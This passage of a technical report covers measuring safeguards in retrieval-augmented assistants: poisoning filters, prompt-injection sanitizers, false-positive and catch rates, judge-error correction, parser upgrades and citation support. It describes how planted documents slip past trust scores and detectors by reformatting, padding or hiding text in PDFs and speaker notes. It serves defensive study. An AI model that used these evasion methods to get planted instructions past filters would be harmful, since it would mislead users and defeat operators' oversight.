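where $s$ is the reputation of the source, $c$ measures how much the passage's wording overlaps with that of the other retrieved passages, and $v$ is its relevance to the question. The system drops passages that score below 0.35. A source on the approved list has $s = 1$, which contributes 0.45 by itself, so the filter can never drop a passage with that label. Sources known to be bad get 0.1 and unknown ones 0.5.

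With these defaults, a passage that loses its bad-source label can get past the filter. Suppose the invented assistant used this formula on a passage with $c = 0.4$ and $v = 0.6$. With the label, the passage scores 0.305 and the filter drops it. Without the label, the source counts as unknown, the score rises to 0.485, and the passage goes to the model.

The experiment used 2.68 million Wikipedia passages and 100 questions. For each question, the researchers planted five documents from an earlier attack called PoisonedRAG, all supporting the same wrong answer. The system gave the attacker's answer 79 per cent of the time without a defence and 1 per cent with all three layers of the defence. The researchers then changed only the formatting of the planted documents, removing a copy of the target question from the start of each document and adding an ordinary title. The first layer stopped none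 of the 500 documents, and the attack succeeded 62 per cent of the time with the defence and 56 per cent without it. On a second collection, the attack succeeded 85 per cent of the time with the defence and 86 per cent without it.

The trust score failed even though the experiment gave it an unrealistic advantage: every planted document was labelled as poisoned, so its source score was always 0.1. But the planted documents resembled one another, and once they made up a large enough share of the results, the overlap measure scored them higher than the clean ones. The researchers had expected this to happen at a share of one half, but they measured thresholds of 0.214 on the main collection, 0.251 on a second and 0.558 on a third. They suggest filtering by source during retrieval to keep planted documents from dominating the results. This was a laboratory attack on chosen questions, so the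 62 per cent figure doesn't estimate the risk to an ordinary company, but the experiment does show that a trust filter can fail even when the source labels are correct.

### New embedding models and indexes

Many controls compare a similarity score with a fixed number. A system might drop passages that score below 0.60 as irrelevant, for example. When the operator replaces the embedding model, the scale of the scores may change while the number 0.60 stays in the configuration. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) includes a comparison of how many documents per query pass various cutoffs with different embedding models:

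| Embedding model | Cutoff 0.50 | Cutoff 0.60 | Cutoff 0.75 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| e5-large-v2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 998.6 |
| gtr-t5-base | 1,000 | 999.5 | 36.8 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 435.8 | 132.7 | 11.9 |
| LaBSE | 47.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

If a team switched from all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to e5-large-v2 and kept a similarity cutoff of 0.60, the filter would run on every query but remove nothing. With LaBSE, the same cutoff would remove nearly everything.

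Some upgrades change scores less. *PoTAS* (2026) studies databases that contain vectors from both an old and a new model during an upgrade, and compares each query's best score under the two. In text-to-text searches, the two score distributions were nearly the same, whether the new model came from the same family or a different one. The gap was larger in searches between text and images, especially when the new model came from a different family. Each case was a single upgrade on one collection, so a team replacing its own model still has to check how its scores change.

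Factors other than the embedding model can also invalidate a cutoff. *Semantic Entanglement in Vector-Based Retrieval* (2026) calls for a separate calibration for each pair of embedding model and document domain. *BalanceRAG* (2026) warns that its calibrated thresholds may need updating if the questions, the documents or the main model change substantially.

The team can choose a new cutoff that removes the same share of passages as the old one. This restores the volume of traffic, but it also forces the block rate to match the baseline, even if the catch rate has changed. An unchanged block rate is then no evidence that the control works, so the team has to run labelled passages through both versions to compare their catch rates.

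Index errors can also go unnoticed. Mohanty and colleagues found that their stored vectors represented the text of each passage without its title. When they added the title to longer passages, the similarity between the new and stored vectors fell from 1.0000 to between 0.43 and 0.68. Building an index one way and searching it the other would have changed their results without producing an error message. They also checked that each vector still matched its text record by re-embedding passages from seven places in the index, including the first and last, and comparing them with the stored vectors. A shift of one row would produce an index that returns fluent but wrong results. If the source class and access label are stored in the same record, the shift would also give each passage its neighbour's class and label. The check takes so little compute that any operator could copy it.

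Even an index with no errors can miss relevant passages, because large systems search only part of the index to save time. At the fastest setting Mohanty and colleagues tried, the search found 72 per cent of the top five passages that a complete search would return. At their chosen setting it found 98 per cent. They argue that missed clean passages help an attacker, whose documents sit close to the question and are still found. If $R$ is the share of the clean passages that the search finds, and $m$ of the $k$ results are planted, the planted share becomes

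$$\frac{m}{m + R(k-m)}$$

With one planted document in five and $R = 0.72$, the planted share rises from 0.20 to about 0.26, above the 0.214 at which the trust score began to favour planted text. An operator who speeds up the search could therefore weaken the filter without changing it. However, the formula assumes that the search doesn't replace missed passages. If it replaces them with other clean passages, the planted share stays at 0.20, though the replacements may answer the question less well.

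### When the ranking holds and the threshold fails

A filter can rank every harmful passage above every harmless one and still block none of them, because it blocks only passages that score above a threshold. Teams often judge filters by this ranking, usually with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful passage gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose harmful passages score about 0.95, harmless ones score about 0.05, and the filter blocks everything above 0.5. If the harmful scores fall to 0.40, the AUROC is still 1, but the filter no longer blocks any harmful passages.

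In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) ran ten filters on the same candidate passages from four collections covering general knowledge, medicine, finance and law. Each collection had between 21,000 and 34,000 documents and 40 evaluation questions. They then removed features that made planted passages easy to recognize, kept the false claims, and checked how many of the altered passages the search still retrieved.

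In the medical collection, planted passages were much shorter than real ones, and a filter that Kumar and Sahaym had trained caught all of them. They then padded the planted passages to normal length with shuffled words from clean documents, which add no meaning. At its deployed threshold, the filter now missed 98.6 per cent, although its AUROC was still 0.953. With a threshold set to allow 5 per cent false positives, it would have missed 32.1 per cent. Its scores still largely separated planted passages from real ones, but the threshold was in the wrong place. The filter had learned to treat short passages as suspicious. When Kumar and Sahaym retrained it without document length as an input, it missed only 2.6 per cent.

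Changing the threshold can't always fix a filter. When the researchers removed both the length difference and the copied question from the medical passages, AUROC fell to 0.503, little better than guessing. In that case, no threshold can separate harmful from harmless passages, so the operator needs a different filter.

They also tested RAGuard, a published filter that they rebuilt from its description, on the original PoisonedRAG passages. Deleting the copied question from the start of each passage raised RAGuard's miss rate from 19.1 to 76.3 per cent and lowered its AUROC from 0.953 to 0.758. Its false-positive rate changed little, from 6.5 to 6.1 per cent. At rates like these, the hypothetical email class would have about 2,750 blocks a day, and only 115 of those would be poisoned passages that the filter misses once the question is deleted.

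Mohanty and colleagues' first layer depended on the same copied question. It blocked documents scoring 0.5 or more, and all 500 original planted documents scored exactly 0.500. Without the copied question, the scores fell to between 0.10 and 0.31. Anyone reading a log of the scores would have seen how fragile this control was before it was attacked, because every planted document it blocked scored exactly at the threshold.

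The size of these failures may not carry over to other systems. Kumar and Sahaym generated the planted text from templates in 15 of their 16 combinations of collection and attack, and the 98.6 per cent figure is for their own filter. A different kind of model trained on the same inputs missed none of the padded passages. Nothing in the experiment changed over time, whereas attackers do change how they write. Operators often cannot learn much from published test results about how a filter will perform. Of 21 published evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym examined, 12 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold in use.

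Monitoring should record the distribution of risk scores for each source class as well as the count above the threshold. If email scores that used to cluster near 0 and 1 start to cluster around 0.4, operators should test the filter even if the block rate looks normal.

### Retrievers that favour low-quality documents

In the block-rate equation, $p$ is the harmful share among the passages the filter examines. This can be much higher than the harmful share of the index, because retrievers rank some kinds of text above others. *Masking or Mitigating?* (2026) describes four such biases that earlier research found in systems that search by meaning. Among documents with equivalent evidence, these systems rank a document higher if it is shorter, repeats the wording of the question, has the relevant information near the start, or mentions the key names often. An attacker can easily write text with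 all of these features.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, measured a related preference on 2,000 Wikipedia documents sorted into three quality tiers. In one version of the collection, 60 per cent of the documents were high-quality, 20 per cent medium and 20 per cent low, but only 6 per cent of the retrieved documents were high-quality and 73 per cent were low-quality. The researchers attribute this to the low-quality documents' simple, confident language, which matches users' questions more closely, and report the same pattern with a second embedding model. Their tiers come from BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity between texts, so "low-quality" here doesn't mean false or untrustworthy.

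Their results on planted text are more directly relevant to $p$. When they added misleading sentences to 30 per cent of the documents, between 2.3 and 2.5 of every five retrieved documents were misleading. That is 46 to 50 per cent, or about 1.6 times the share in the full collection. If a new ranker had the same effect on the invented email class, harmful passages would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 per cent of those examined. With the filter unchanged, blocks would rise from 578 to about 685 a day, which would look like more effective filtering even though misses would also rise, from 20 to 32.

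Yu and colleagues also tested filters applied after retrieval, including one based on the source and one based on a similarity threshold. Neither reduced the share of dangerous answers from a small language model, and the differences were mostly within about 0.05. This is weak evidence against such filters, because the outcome was measured so roughly that a real benefit could easily have been hidden. The scenarios were synthetic, and the automated judge that rated the answers agreed poorly with people and greatly overestimated danger. At the lowest level of poisoning, even removing exactly the planted documents gave a higher danger rate than using no filter.

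The retrieval figures don't depend on that judge, and an operator can produce similar ones without labelling anything. For a fixed set of questions, the operator records each source class's share of the index, of the candidates the search returns, and of the passages that remain after ranking. If web pages make up 10 per cent of the candidates and 25 per cent of the final passages after a release, the ranker is raising the share of untrusted text the filter must handle, regardless of the block rate.

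## Measuring sanitization errors

A count of blocked passages misses the errors a filter makes when it edits passages. If the hypothetical assistant's filter cuts one line from a supplier's email and passes the rest, the count doesn't show whether that line was an attack or the delivery date. According to *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026), sanitization should remove planted instructions and keep as much harmless, relevant text as possible. An operator has to measure how well the filter does each.

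### How sanitizers work and fail

The simplest sanitizers apply fixed rules, some to a document's format and others to suspicious wording. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) uses a test pipeline that removes hidden and off-screen page elements and separately normalizes characters so that invisible or lookalike ones can't disguise a word. *SPILLWAY* (2026) describes a sanitizer that replaces suspicious text with a harmless placeholder, without calling a model. For example, it replaces any claim that a payee's bank account has changed, along with the new account. This could stop a fraudulent payment, but it would also remove the most important fact from a genuine notice sent by a supplier that had changed banks.

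Rules work well in web security, where software can remove or encode dangerous characters. *PISanitizer* (2025) explains that text for language models is harder to sanitize because nothing clearly separates instructions from data, so the sanitizer has to interpret what the text means.

Many sanitizers use a classifier to score each segment of a passage, then delete the segments that score above a threshold. The classifier can miss a harmful segment, delete a harmless one, or cut in the wrong place and leave part of an attack behind. The sanitizer in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) classifies individual tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Its detector runs on every input, but a separate setting controls removal, so it is another control that can flag attacks without acting on them.

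A third kind of sanitizer uses a language model to rewrite the passage. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a model to copy a document without its planted instructions. In early experiments, the model sometimes deleted the attack but invented an ending for the document, or repeated text endlessly. Filtering a whole structured record at once could also break its format. The researchers trained the model on documents that end abruptly, gave it a new end marker, and filtered each field of a record separately. The finished sanitizer reduced the average success rate of attacks from over 40 per cent to about 2 per cent, and performance on ordinary tasks fell by about 1 per cent.

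An operator can detect invented text without labels. If a sanitizer is only supposed to delete, any word in its output that was not in its input is an error, unless it is part of one of the sanitizer's own placeholders. Comparing the input with the output also gives the share of text deleted from each passage, and the comparison takes little enough compute to run on all traffic.

*Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) measures a related quantity called retention, the share of clean characters that remain after sanitization. The researchers inserted an instruction into the middle of document chunks, ran three sanitizers on them, and counted how often six language models followed the instruction:

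| Sanitizer | Answers that followed the instruction | Clean text retained |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 87.7% | – |
| Keyword and pattern rules | 12.6% | 100.0% |
| Classifier | 22.0% | 93.0% |
| Language model that finds text to delete | 66.3% | 98.4% |

The keyword rules did best, but many of the planted instructions were simple commands to override the task, which such rules catch easily. The rules did worse when an instruction was spread over several lines. The classifier removed the most clean text, probably because it misclassified technical passages as attacks.

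A sanitizer can retain most of a text and still change its meaning. If it deletes "Do not ship before payment clears." from a 2,000-character email, it retains 98 per cent of the text but removes an instruction the purchasing department needs. The operator should count every harmless passage that the sanitizer wrongly alters as a false positive, even if the passage still reaches the model, and separately record how many of these edits removed something the user needed.

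### False positives and wrong flags

The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of wrong flags, which is the proportion of all flagged passages that are harmless. With the symbols of the block-rate equation, this share is

$$\text{share of wrong flags} = \frac{(1-p)f}{p\,r + (1-p)f}$$

In the invented email class at launch, the filter wrongly flags only 1 per cent of harmless email (the false-positive rate), but these errors make up 398 of the 578 daily flags, or 69 per cent. A reviewer who reads only flagged passages might therefore conclude that the filter is terrible.

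The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how common attacks are. If the phishing campaign ends and harmful passages fall from 200 a day to 20, the same filter makes about 400 wrong flags and 18 correct ones. The share that are wrong rises to 96 per cent, even though the filter has not drifted.

*StepShield* (2026) reports tests of monitors that detect AI agents acting against their instructions. One monitor caught 95.4 per cent of the bad cases, with a false-positive rate of 5.6 per cent. Since 8.1 per cent of the test cases were bad, about 40 per cent of its alerts were wrong. At the same two rates in the invented email class, where only 0.5 per cent of passages are harmful, 92 per cent of its alerts would be wrong. Operators who use the share of wrong alerts from a published test therefore need to adjust it for the share of harmful items in their own data.

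### Labelling a sample

Reviewers need to label both flagged and passed passages to estimate these rates from live traffic. A random sample of 1,000 emails would contain only about 14 flagged ones, so the operator should sample the two groups separately. For example, reviewers could label 200 of the 578 flagged passages and 1,000 of the 39,422 that passed.

Reviewers should see the original passage and the written policy, but not the filter's decision, which could influence their judgement. The question they answer should also be simple. In *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), two people labelled the same 200 prompts from a set meant to be harmless. They agreed on whether a prompt was harmless in 199 cases, but on whether it was related to security in only 151.

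A language model can do most of the labelling by acting as a judge in place of a reviewer. *Persona Guardrail*, a paper from Uber (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026), describes a judge that receives the policy and the interaction but not the guardrail's decision. Cases where the judge and the guardrail disagree go to independent adjudication, along with a sample of cases where they agree. The sample is necessary because both can make the same mistake.

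Suppose the reviewers find that 138 of the 200 flagged passages in the sample are harmless, as are all 1,000 of the passed ones. Each flagged passage in the sample represents 2.89 in the traffic, and each passed one represents about 39.4. Applying these weights gives an estimated 399 wrong flags among about 39,800 harmless passages, a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Combining the samples without weights would overstate the rate as 138 out of 1,138, or 12 per cent, because the operator deliberately oversampled flagged passages.

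The catch rate is much harder to estimate. The true rate is 90 per cent, and the filter misses 20 harmful passages among the 39,422 it passes. A sample of 1,000 passed passages therefore contains about 0.5 misses on average. There is a 60 per cent chance that it contains none, in which case the estimated catch rate is 100 per cent. If it contains one, that passage represents 39 misses and the estimate falls to 82 per cent; if it contains two, the estimate is 69 per cent.

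Even if the catch rate falls to 50 per cent and misses rise to 100 a day, there is a 28 per cent chance that the sample contains one miss or none. Reviewers would have to read nearly 20,000 passages to find 10 of the original 20 misses.

Sampling more heavily just below the filter's threshold helps find missed attacks if their scores are borderline. But a filter can also score an attack as clearly safe, and this method won't find those misses any faster. To measure the catch rate, operators need to run seeded tests, in which they insert known harmful passages and count how many the filter catches.

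### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge also makes mistakes, so the rate it reports needs correcting. Its sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of true cases it recognizes, and its specificity, $q_0$, is the share of non-cases it correctly rejects. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the rate that such a judge would report, $\hat p$, if the true rate were $\theta$:

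$$\hat p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose a judge compares 1,000 edited passages with their originals and reports that 8 per cent lost something the user needed. If its sensitivity is 90 per cent and its specificity 95 per cent, the true rate is

$$\theta = \frac{0.08 + 0.95 - 1}{0.95 + 0.90 - 1} = \frac{0.03}{0.85} \approx 0.035$$

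or about 3.5 per cent. Of the 80 passages the judge marked as damaged, only about 32 really were. The other 48 come from its 5 per cent error rate on roughly 965 undamaged passages.

The judge's sensitivity and specificity have to be estimated from passages that people have also labelled, and the uncertainty in these estimates can be large. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. If people had labelled 200 damaged and 200 undamaged passages to calibrate this judge, the 95 per cent interval for the true rate would run from 0 to about 7 per cent. Having the judge label more passages would help little, because most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate.

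Lee and colleagues therefore recommend a small pilot, for instance 10 human labels of each type, to decide how to divide the rest. In this example, most labels should go to undamaged passages. Labeling 360 undamaged and 40 damaged passages reduces the margin of error from about 4.1 to 3.4 percentage points for the same amount of human work.

The correction fails when the judge is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable as the denominator, $q_0+q_1-1$, approaches zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge in a production system that recognized only about 20 per cent of the kinds of failure under study. An operator can infer almost nothing about the true rate from such a judge's reported rate of zero. The same study warns that an operator can't correct a rate per passage with a sensitivity measured on whole documents.

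A judge also cannot easily solve the problem of rare misses. One with 95 per cent specificity would mark about 5.0 per cent of the passed emails as harmful when there are 20 misses a day and about 5.2 per cent when there are 100, and nearly all of these would be false alarms.

An operator can reuse a judge's calibration when attacks become more or less common, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A new judge model, a revised prompt or a new type of document can change both, so the operator needs new human labels after any of these changes. Flagged and passed passages also need separate calibration, because flagged passages contain more of the wording that causes judging errors.

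### Error rates on harmless text

Published tests report very different false-positive rates, partly because they use different kinds of text. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on the output of software tools that AI agents call. Liu used two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and ran the correct tool calls for each task without any attack, so every flag was a false positive. A task counted as stopped if a detector flagged any of its outputs. The results for four of the detectors show the range:

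| Detector | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | τ-bench outputs flagged | AgentDojo attacks caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 69.4% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 2.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% |

PIGuard classified "Password updated." as an attack with very high confidence. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5 per cent of ordinary web pages and 1.2 per cent of business emails, but testing it on ordinary text would not have predicted its behaviour on tool output. False-positive rates on one of the two agent benchmarks predicted those on the other fairly well.

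The last column comes from a separate test with planted attacks, for which Liu adjusted each detector's threshold to allow 1 per cent false positives. At its adjusted threshold, PIGuard caught 95.1 per cent of attacks in another benchmark, BIPIA, but it had been trained on 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. All these catch rates are optimistic because Liu set the thresholds on the same harmless data used in the test, and the attacks were not adapted to the detectors.

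A question that retrieves more passages is also more likely to be affected by an error. The pump-seal question retrieves 4 email passages. If the false-positive rate is 1 per cent and errors are independent, about 4 per cent of such questions would have at least one email wrongly altered.

Detectors have particular difficulty with text about security. Shire and Kim collected 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as system prompts and attacks. Their best detector had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.988 on ordinary test data, but it blocked 31 per cent of the harmless prompts from public collections and 48 per cent of those written for the test. In one training run, about a third of all the harmless prompts scored 0.9 or more, so a slightly higher threshold would still have blocked them. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to provoke errors, and they warn against reading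 the results as rates for normal traffic.

In the same study, a simple set of keyword rules caught 3.5 per cent of ordinary attacks but flagged 23 per cent of the harmless security prompts. In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, keyword rules were the best sanitizer. Both results are possible because rules can work very well on the phrases they were written for and badly on everything else.

Harmless prompts that contain more suspicious words can produce more false positives. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that one guard model, Granite, flagged 1.8 per cent of harmless prompts containing one such word and 10.6 per cent of those containing three. Another model flagged none in either group. For retrieved documents, *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 5.7 per cent with all its defences active. Most errors involved text that resembled instructions,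 such as technical documentation.

Figures from production are rarer. Pal and colleagues report that Persona Guardrail wrongly blocks less than 1 per cent of legitimate interactions and wrongly allows less than 2 per cent of the interactions it should block. On their own test set, the best configuration's rates were 3.6 and 4.7 per cent. The guardrail checks users' requests and the assistant's final answers, mainly to keep each assistant within its intended job. It doesn't inspect retrieved passages, so these rates are weak evidence of how well a sanitizer would handle a poisoned document.

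The system also rejects 2.1 per cent of prompts before the model examines them, because they are too long for the guardrail. The false-block rate of under 1 per cent presumably excludes most of these. An operator comparing such figures should check whether they include items that the control rejected without analysing them.

### How complaints loosen a threshold

A sanitizer that does nothing has a false-positive rate of zero. A falling rate can therefore mean that the sanitizer has improved or that it has become too lenient. Suppose the hypothetical operator raises the score at which the email filter acts:

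| Invented email class, per day | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| False-positive rate | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Harmless passages altered | 398 | 159 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 69% | 53% | 33% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| Harmful passages missed | 20 | 60 | 120 |

Everything that users and reviewers of flagged passages can see gets better from left to right. Meanwhile, the number of missed attacks rises sixfold.

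Complaints push the filter's threshold up, which weakens the filter. An employee notices when half an email is missing, but probably won't notice a planted instruction that the filter failed to remove, so the support team hears only about the first kind of error. Each small increase closes some tickets and looks reasonable on its own, so the filter can become very weak without anyone deciding to weaken it.

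Exempting particular senders has a similar effect. If the operator exempts a supplier whose emails cause many false alarms, the false-positive rate falls, but the filter no longer checks that supplier's emails for attacks. The operator should still count the exempted passages as arrivals, so that screening coverage falls too.

Accepting more misses is sometimes sensible. Pal and colleagues compared several models for their guardrail. The three smallest approved only 49 to 93 per cent of legitimate requests, depending on the model and the test set. The chosen model approved 99 to 100 per cent, but it let through 15 per cent of a general set of attacks, compared with 7 to 12 per cent for the smaller ones. Another model let through only 7 per cent and approved 96 to 99 per cent of legitimate requests, but it was too slow. The team measured both kinds of error before choosing, whereas an operator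 responding to complaints often has figures for only one.

Operators should test every threshold change and every new exemption on labelled passages and record both the false-positive rate and the catch rate. They should also investigate unexplained improvements. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies guardrails whose threshold stays fixed while the underlying model changes. It counts a guardrail as damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubles or falls by at least half. For the invented email class, a drop from 398 to 199 wrong flags a day would be enough reason to check the catch rate.

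A retrained classifier needs a new threshold, even if the training data and the type of model are the same. Shire and Kim trained one detector five times with different random starting points and chose the best threshold each time. The thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

### Parser changes

A sanitizer can only check the text that the parser extracts. In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) tested 16 PDF-processing systems and found that they can extract different text from the same file. Replacing or upgrading a parser can therefore hide content from a sanitizer that hasn't changed.

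The parser may also discard evidence that the sanitizer needs. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) built 29,322 artificial PDFs, a third of them with instructions that a person viewing the page would not see. A detector that received only the extracted text missed many of them, because the text no longer showed that the instructions had been hidden. A detector that also used the file's structure had an F1 score of 0.960, though the researchers don't claim that it would do as well on real PDFs.

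Many parser changes are ordinary improvements. Docling is an open-source parser that converts office files, PDFs and web pages. According to Docling, every item it extracts has a "content layer", which is "body" by default. NewReleases' *github docling-project/docling v2.91.0* lists a fix that moves PowerPoint speaker notes to their own layer. If an application sends only the body to its sanitizer but includes the notes when it builds the prompt, this fix lets the notes reach the prompt unsanitized. Dedoc's *Changelog* describes a similar change in another parser, which in June 2026 began to extract comments from Word files and store them as annotations to the text.

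Hidden text needs the same attention. NewReleases' *github docling-project/docling v2.49.0* records that Docling began to label hidden Excel sheets as invisible. A sanitizer can use this label to remove the sheets, but the label has no effect if the next program in the pipeline ignores it.

A change in how a parser reads tables can alter which words appear together. NewReleases' *github docling-project/docling v2.72.0* lists a new way of finding the edges of Excel tables and handling merged cells. A sentence that used to be in one cell may then be split or repeated, so a rule that looks for the whole sentence may no longer match it. A change in how a parser extracts images can also add or remove text. Thienpreecha and Subramanian point out that software that reads only the embedded text can miss words in an image, and software that reads only the image of the page can miss text hidden in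 the file.

Character encoding affects both rules and classifiers, because two words that look the same on screen may consist of different characters. NewReleases' *github docling-project/docling v2.87.0* lists a change to how Docling converts joined letters and special symbols in PDFs. The change probably improves the text, but it also means that the sanitizer receives different text from that used in its approval test.

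Most sanitizers judge one passage at a time, so chunk boundaries can affect their errors. If a new boundary falls in the middle of an instruction, each half may look harmless and the sanitizer may miss the instruction. Larger chunks may cause more false positives because they contain more suspicious words. *When Knowledge Changes* (2026) tests retrieval systems by merging, splitting and shifting chunks, and operators can test a sanitizer in the same way.

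Before a parser upgrade, the operator should run the old and new versions on the same few hundred documents, covering every file type in use, and compare:

| Parser change | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Text moves to another field | Characters in each field, and the share of them that the sanitizer receives |
| Different handling of hidden text | Characters labelled hidden, and extracted characters that are not visible on the page |
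| Different handling of tables | Number of tables and cells, and the share of cells with missing or repeated text |
| Different handling of images | Number of images, the share that yield text, and the number of pages with no text |
| Different character encoding | Share of characters that are invisible, unreadable or from an unexpected alphabet |
| New chunk boundaries | Passage lengths, and the share of verdicts that change when boundaries shift by half a passage |

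A difference doesn't prove that the sanitizer has become weaker, but it shows which documents to inspect. If a new parser finds 30 per cent fewer table cells in the same spreadsheets, someone should find out where the missing text went before the upgrade goes live.

In live traffic, the most useful measurement is the share of retrieved characters in the prompt that the sanitizer examined. Counting passages is not enough because, as Liao's reproduced cases show, a check can keep running after the content it needs has moved to another field. Suppose that, after the Docling change, speaker notes make up 6 per cent of the retrieved text in the invented assistant's prompts, and the sanitizer reads only the body. It still returns a verdict for every passage, so screening coverage is 100 per cent by passage but 94 per cent by character.

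## Measuring citation coverage and support

The model writes its answer from the passages that remain after sanitization. Because the answer alone does not show whether the pump seals will arrive on Monday, an output guardrail can require the sentence to cite a document, then look up that document and check that it gives Monday as the delivery date. The guardrail can also reject a citation to a document that the retriever did not return, or to a source class that the policy does not allow for that kind of claim. If a claim has no acceptable citation, the guardrail can remove it or replace the whole answer with a statement that the documents do not settle the question.

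This control compares an answer with its source, so it can't detect that the source is false. If a fraudulent email gives a new bank account for the supplier, an answer that repeats the account number and cites the email passes the support check. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a wrong answer can have a correct citation. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) concludes that operators of search engines that write answers also have to assess who published a page, because anyone can publish one that scores well on checks of its content.

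### Coverage, precision and supported coverage

Citation coverage counts any claim that carries a citation, whatever the cited document contains, so it is cheap to compute and easy to satisfy with bad citations. Two other measures take support into account:

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their claim}}{\text{all citations}}$$

$$\text{supported coverage} = \frac{\text{claims with a supporting citation}}{\text{all claims}}$$

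Both come from ALCE, a benchmark introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023). The second is called citation recall in ALCE, and *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) defines it as the percentage of sentences that follow from the passages they cite. It is unrelated to a filter's recall, which is its catch rate.

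Suppose the assistant summarizes a supplier contract in 10 factual claims. Eight claims have one citation each, and six of those citations support their claims. The team then edits the prompt to require a citation for every statement. The model now cites a passage for each of the two remaining claims, but neither passage supports its claim.

| Invented contract summary | Before the edit | After the edit |
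|---|---:|---:|
| Claims | 10 | 10 |
| Claims with a citation | 8 | 10 |
| Claims with a supporting citation | 6 | 6 |
| Citation coverage | 80% | 100% |
| Citation precision | 75% | 60% |
| Supported coverage | 60% | 60% |

A team that tracks only coverage would see a large improvement, even though the reader can verify no more of the answer than before. The edit may also have disabled a guardrail. An output check that blocks uncited claims would have caught two of the four unsupported claims before the edit and would catch none now, even though the check itself has not changed.

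### From an answer to a count

To calculate these figures, software first splits the answer into sentences and discards those that make no factual claim. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives a judge a rule for this step. Numbers, results, comparisons and attributions need citations, but transitions, restatements of the question and summaries of claims already cited do not. Some sentences also need context before anyone can check them. For example, if "they" refers to pump seals, the software should rewrite "They arrive on Monday" as "The pump seals arrive on Monday."

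The next step is to match citations to claims, and the choice of rule can greatly change the result. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts a citation as covering only the nearest claim before it. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) counts a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it. If a paragraph makes four claims and ends with one citation, its coverage is 25 per cent under the first rule and 100 per cent under the second. Either rule is defensible, but an operator who switches between them will see coverage change even if the assistant's behaviour has not.

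A judge then compares each claim with the cited text, which should come from the assistant's own records because a web page may have changed since the model read it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) took the text from its systems' logs, which also avoided paywalls and inconsistencies between page-reading tools.

The judge's verdicts should include partial support. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a model wrote that a pregnant patient should be advised about low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks, but the guideline passage it quoted recommended the aspirin without mentioning the starting week. Only full support should count towards supported coverage. The operator should also correct the total for the judge's errors, as with sanitization errors.

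*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a more thorough method. It made two grids for each answer, with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid records which sources each statement cites, and the other records which sources support it. Comparing the grids reveals cited sources that don't support the statement and supporting sources that weren't cited for it. For an answer with 10 statements and 20 sources, the second grid takes 200 judgements, so the invented operator would use this method on a sample.

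Refusals should be counted separately from answers. A refusal such as "The documents do not give a delivery date" needs no citation, and scoring it as 0 or 100 per cent would distort the average. The operator should report the share of questions refused alongside the supported coverage of the answers.

If a guardrail removes unsupported claims, the operator should measure the model's draft as well as the delivered answer. A fall in the draft's supported coverage shows that the guardrail has more claims to remove. The operator needs to score the delivered answer with a different judge from the one inside the guardrail. Otherwise the judge scores only claims it has already approved, and the result is 100 per cent however poor the judge is.

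### What recent studies found

Zhang and colleagues tested a retrieval assistant of the kind a company might build. They gave 14 models the same retrieved sections of four clinical guidelines and 222 synthetic questions, and told them to attach a verbatim quote to every claim. The results for four of the models show how much depends on what one counts:

| Model | Claims with a citation | At least partly supported by a verbatim quote | Fully supported | Fully supported after a search of the sections provided |
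|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-5-mini | 100.0% | 98.9% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| gpt-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| claude-opus-5 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
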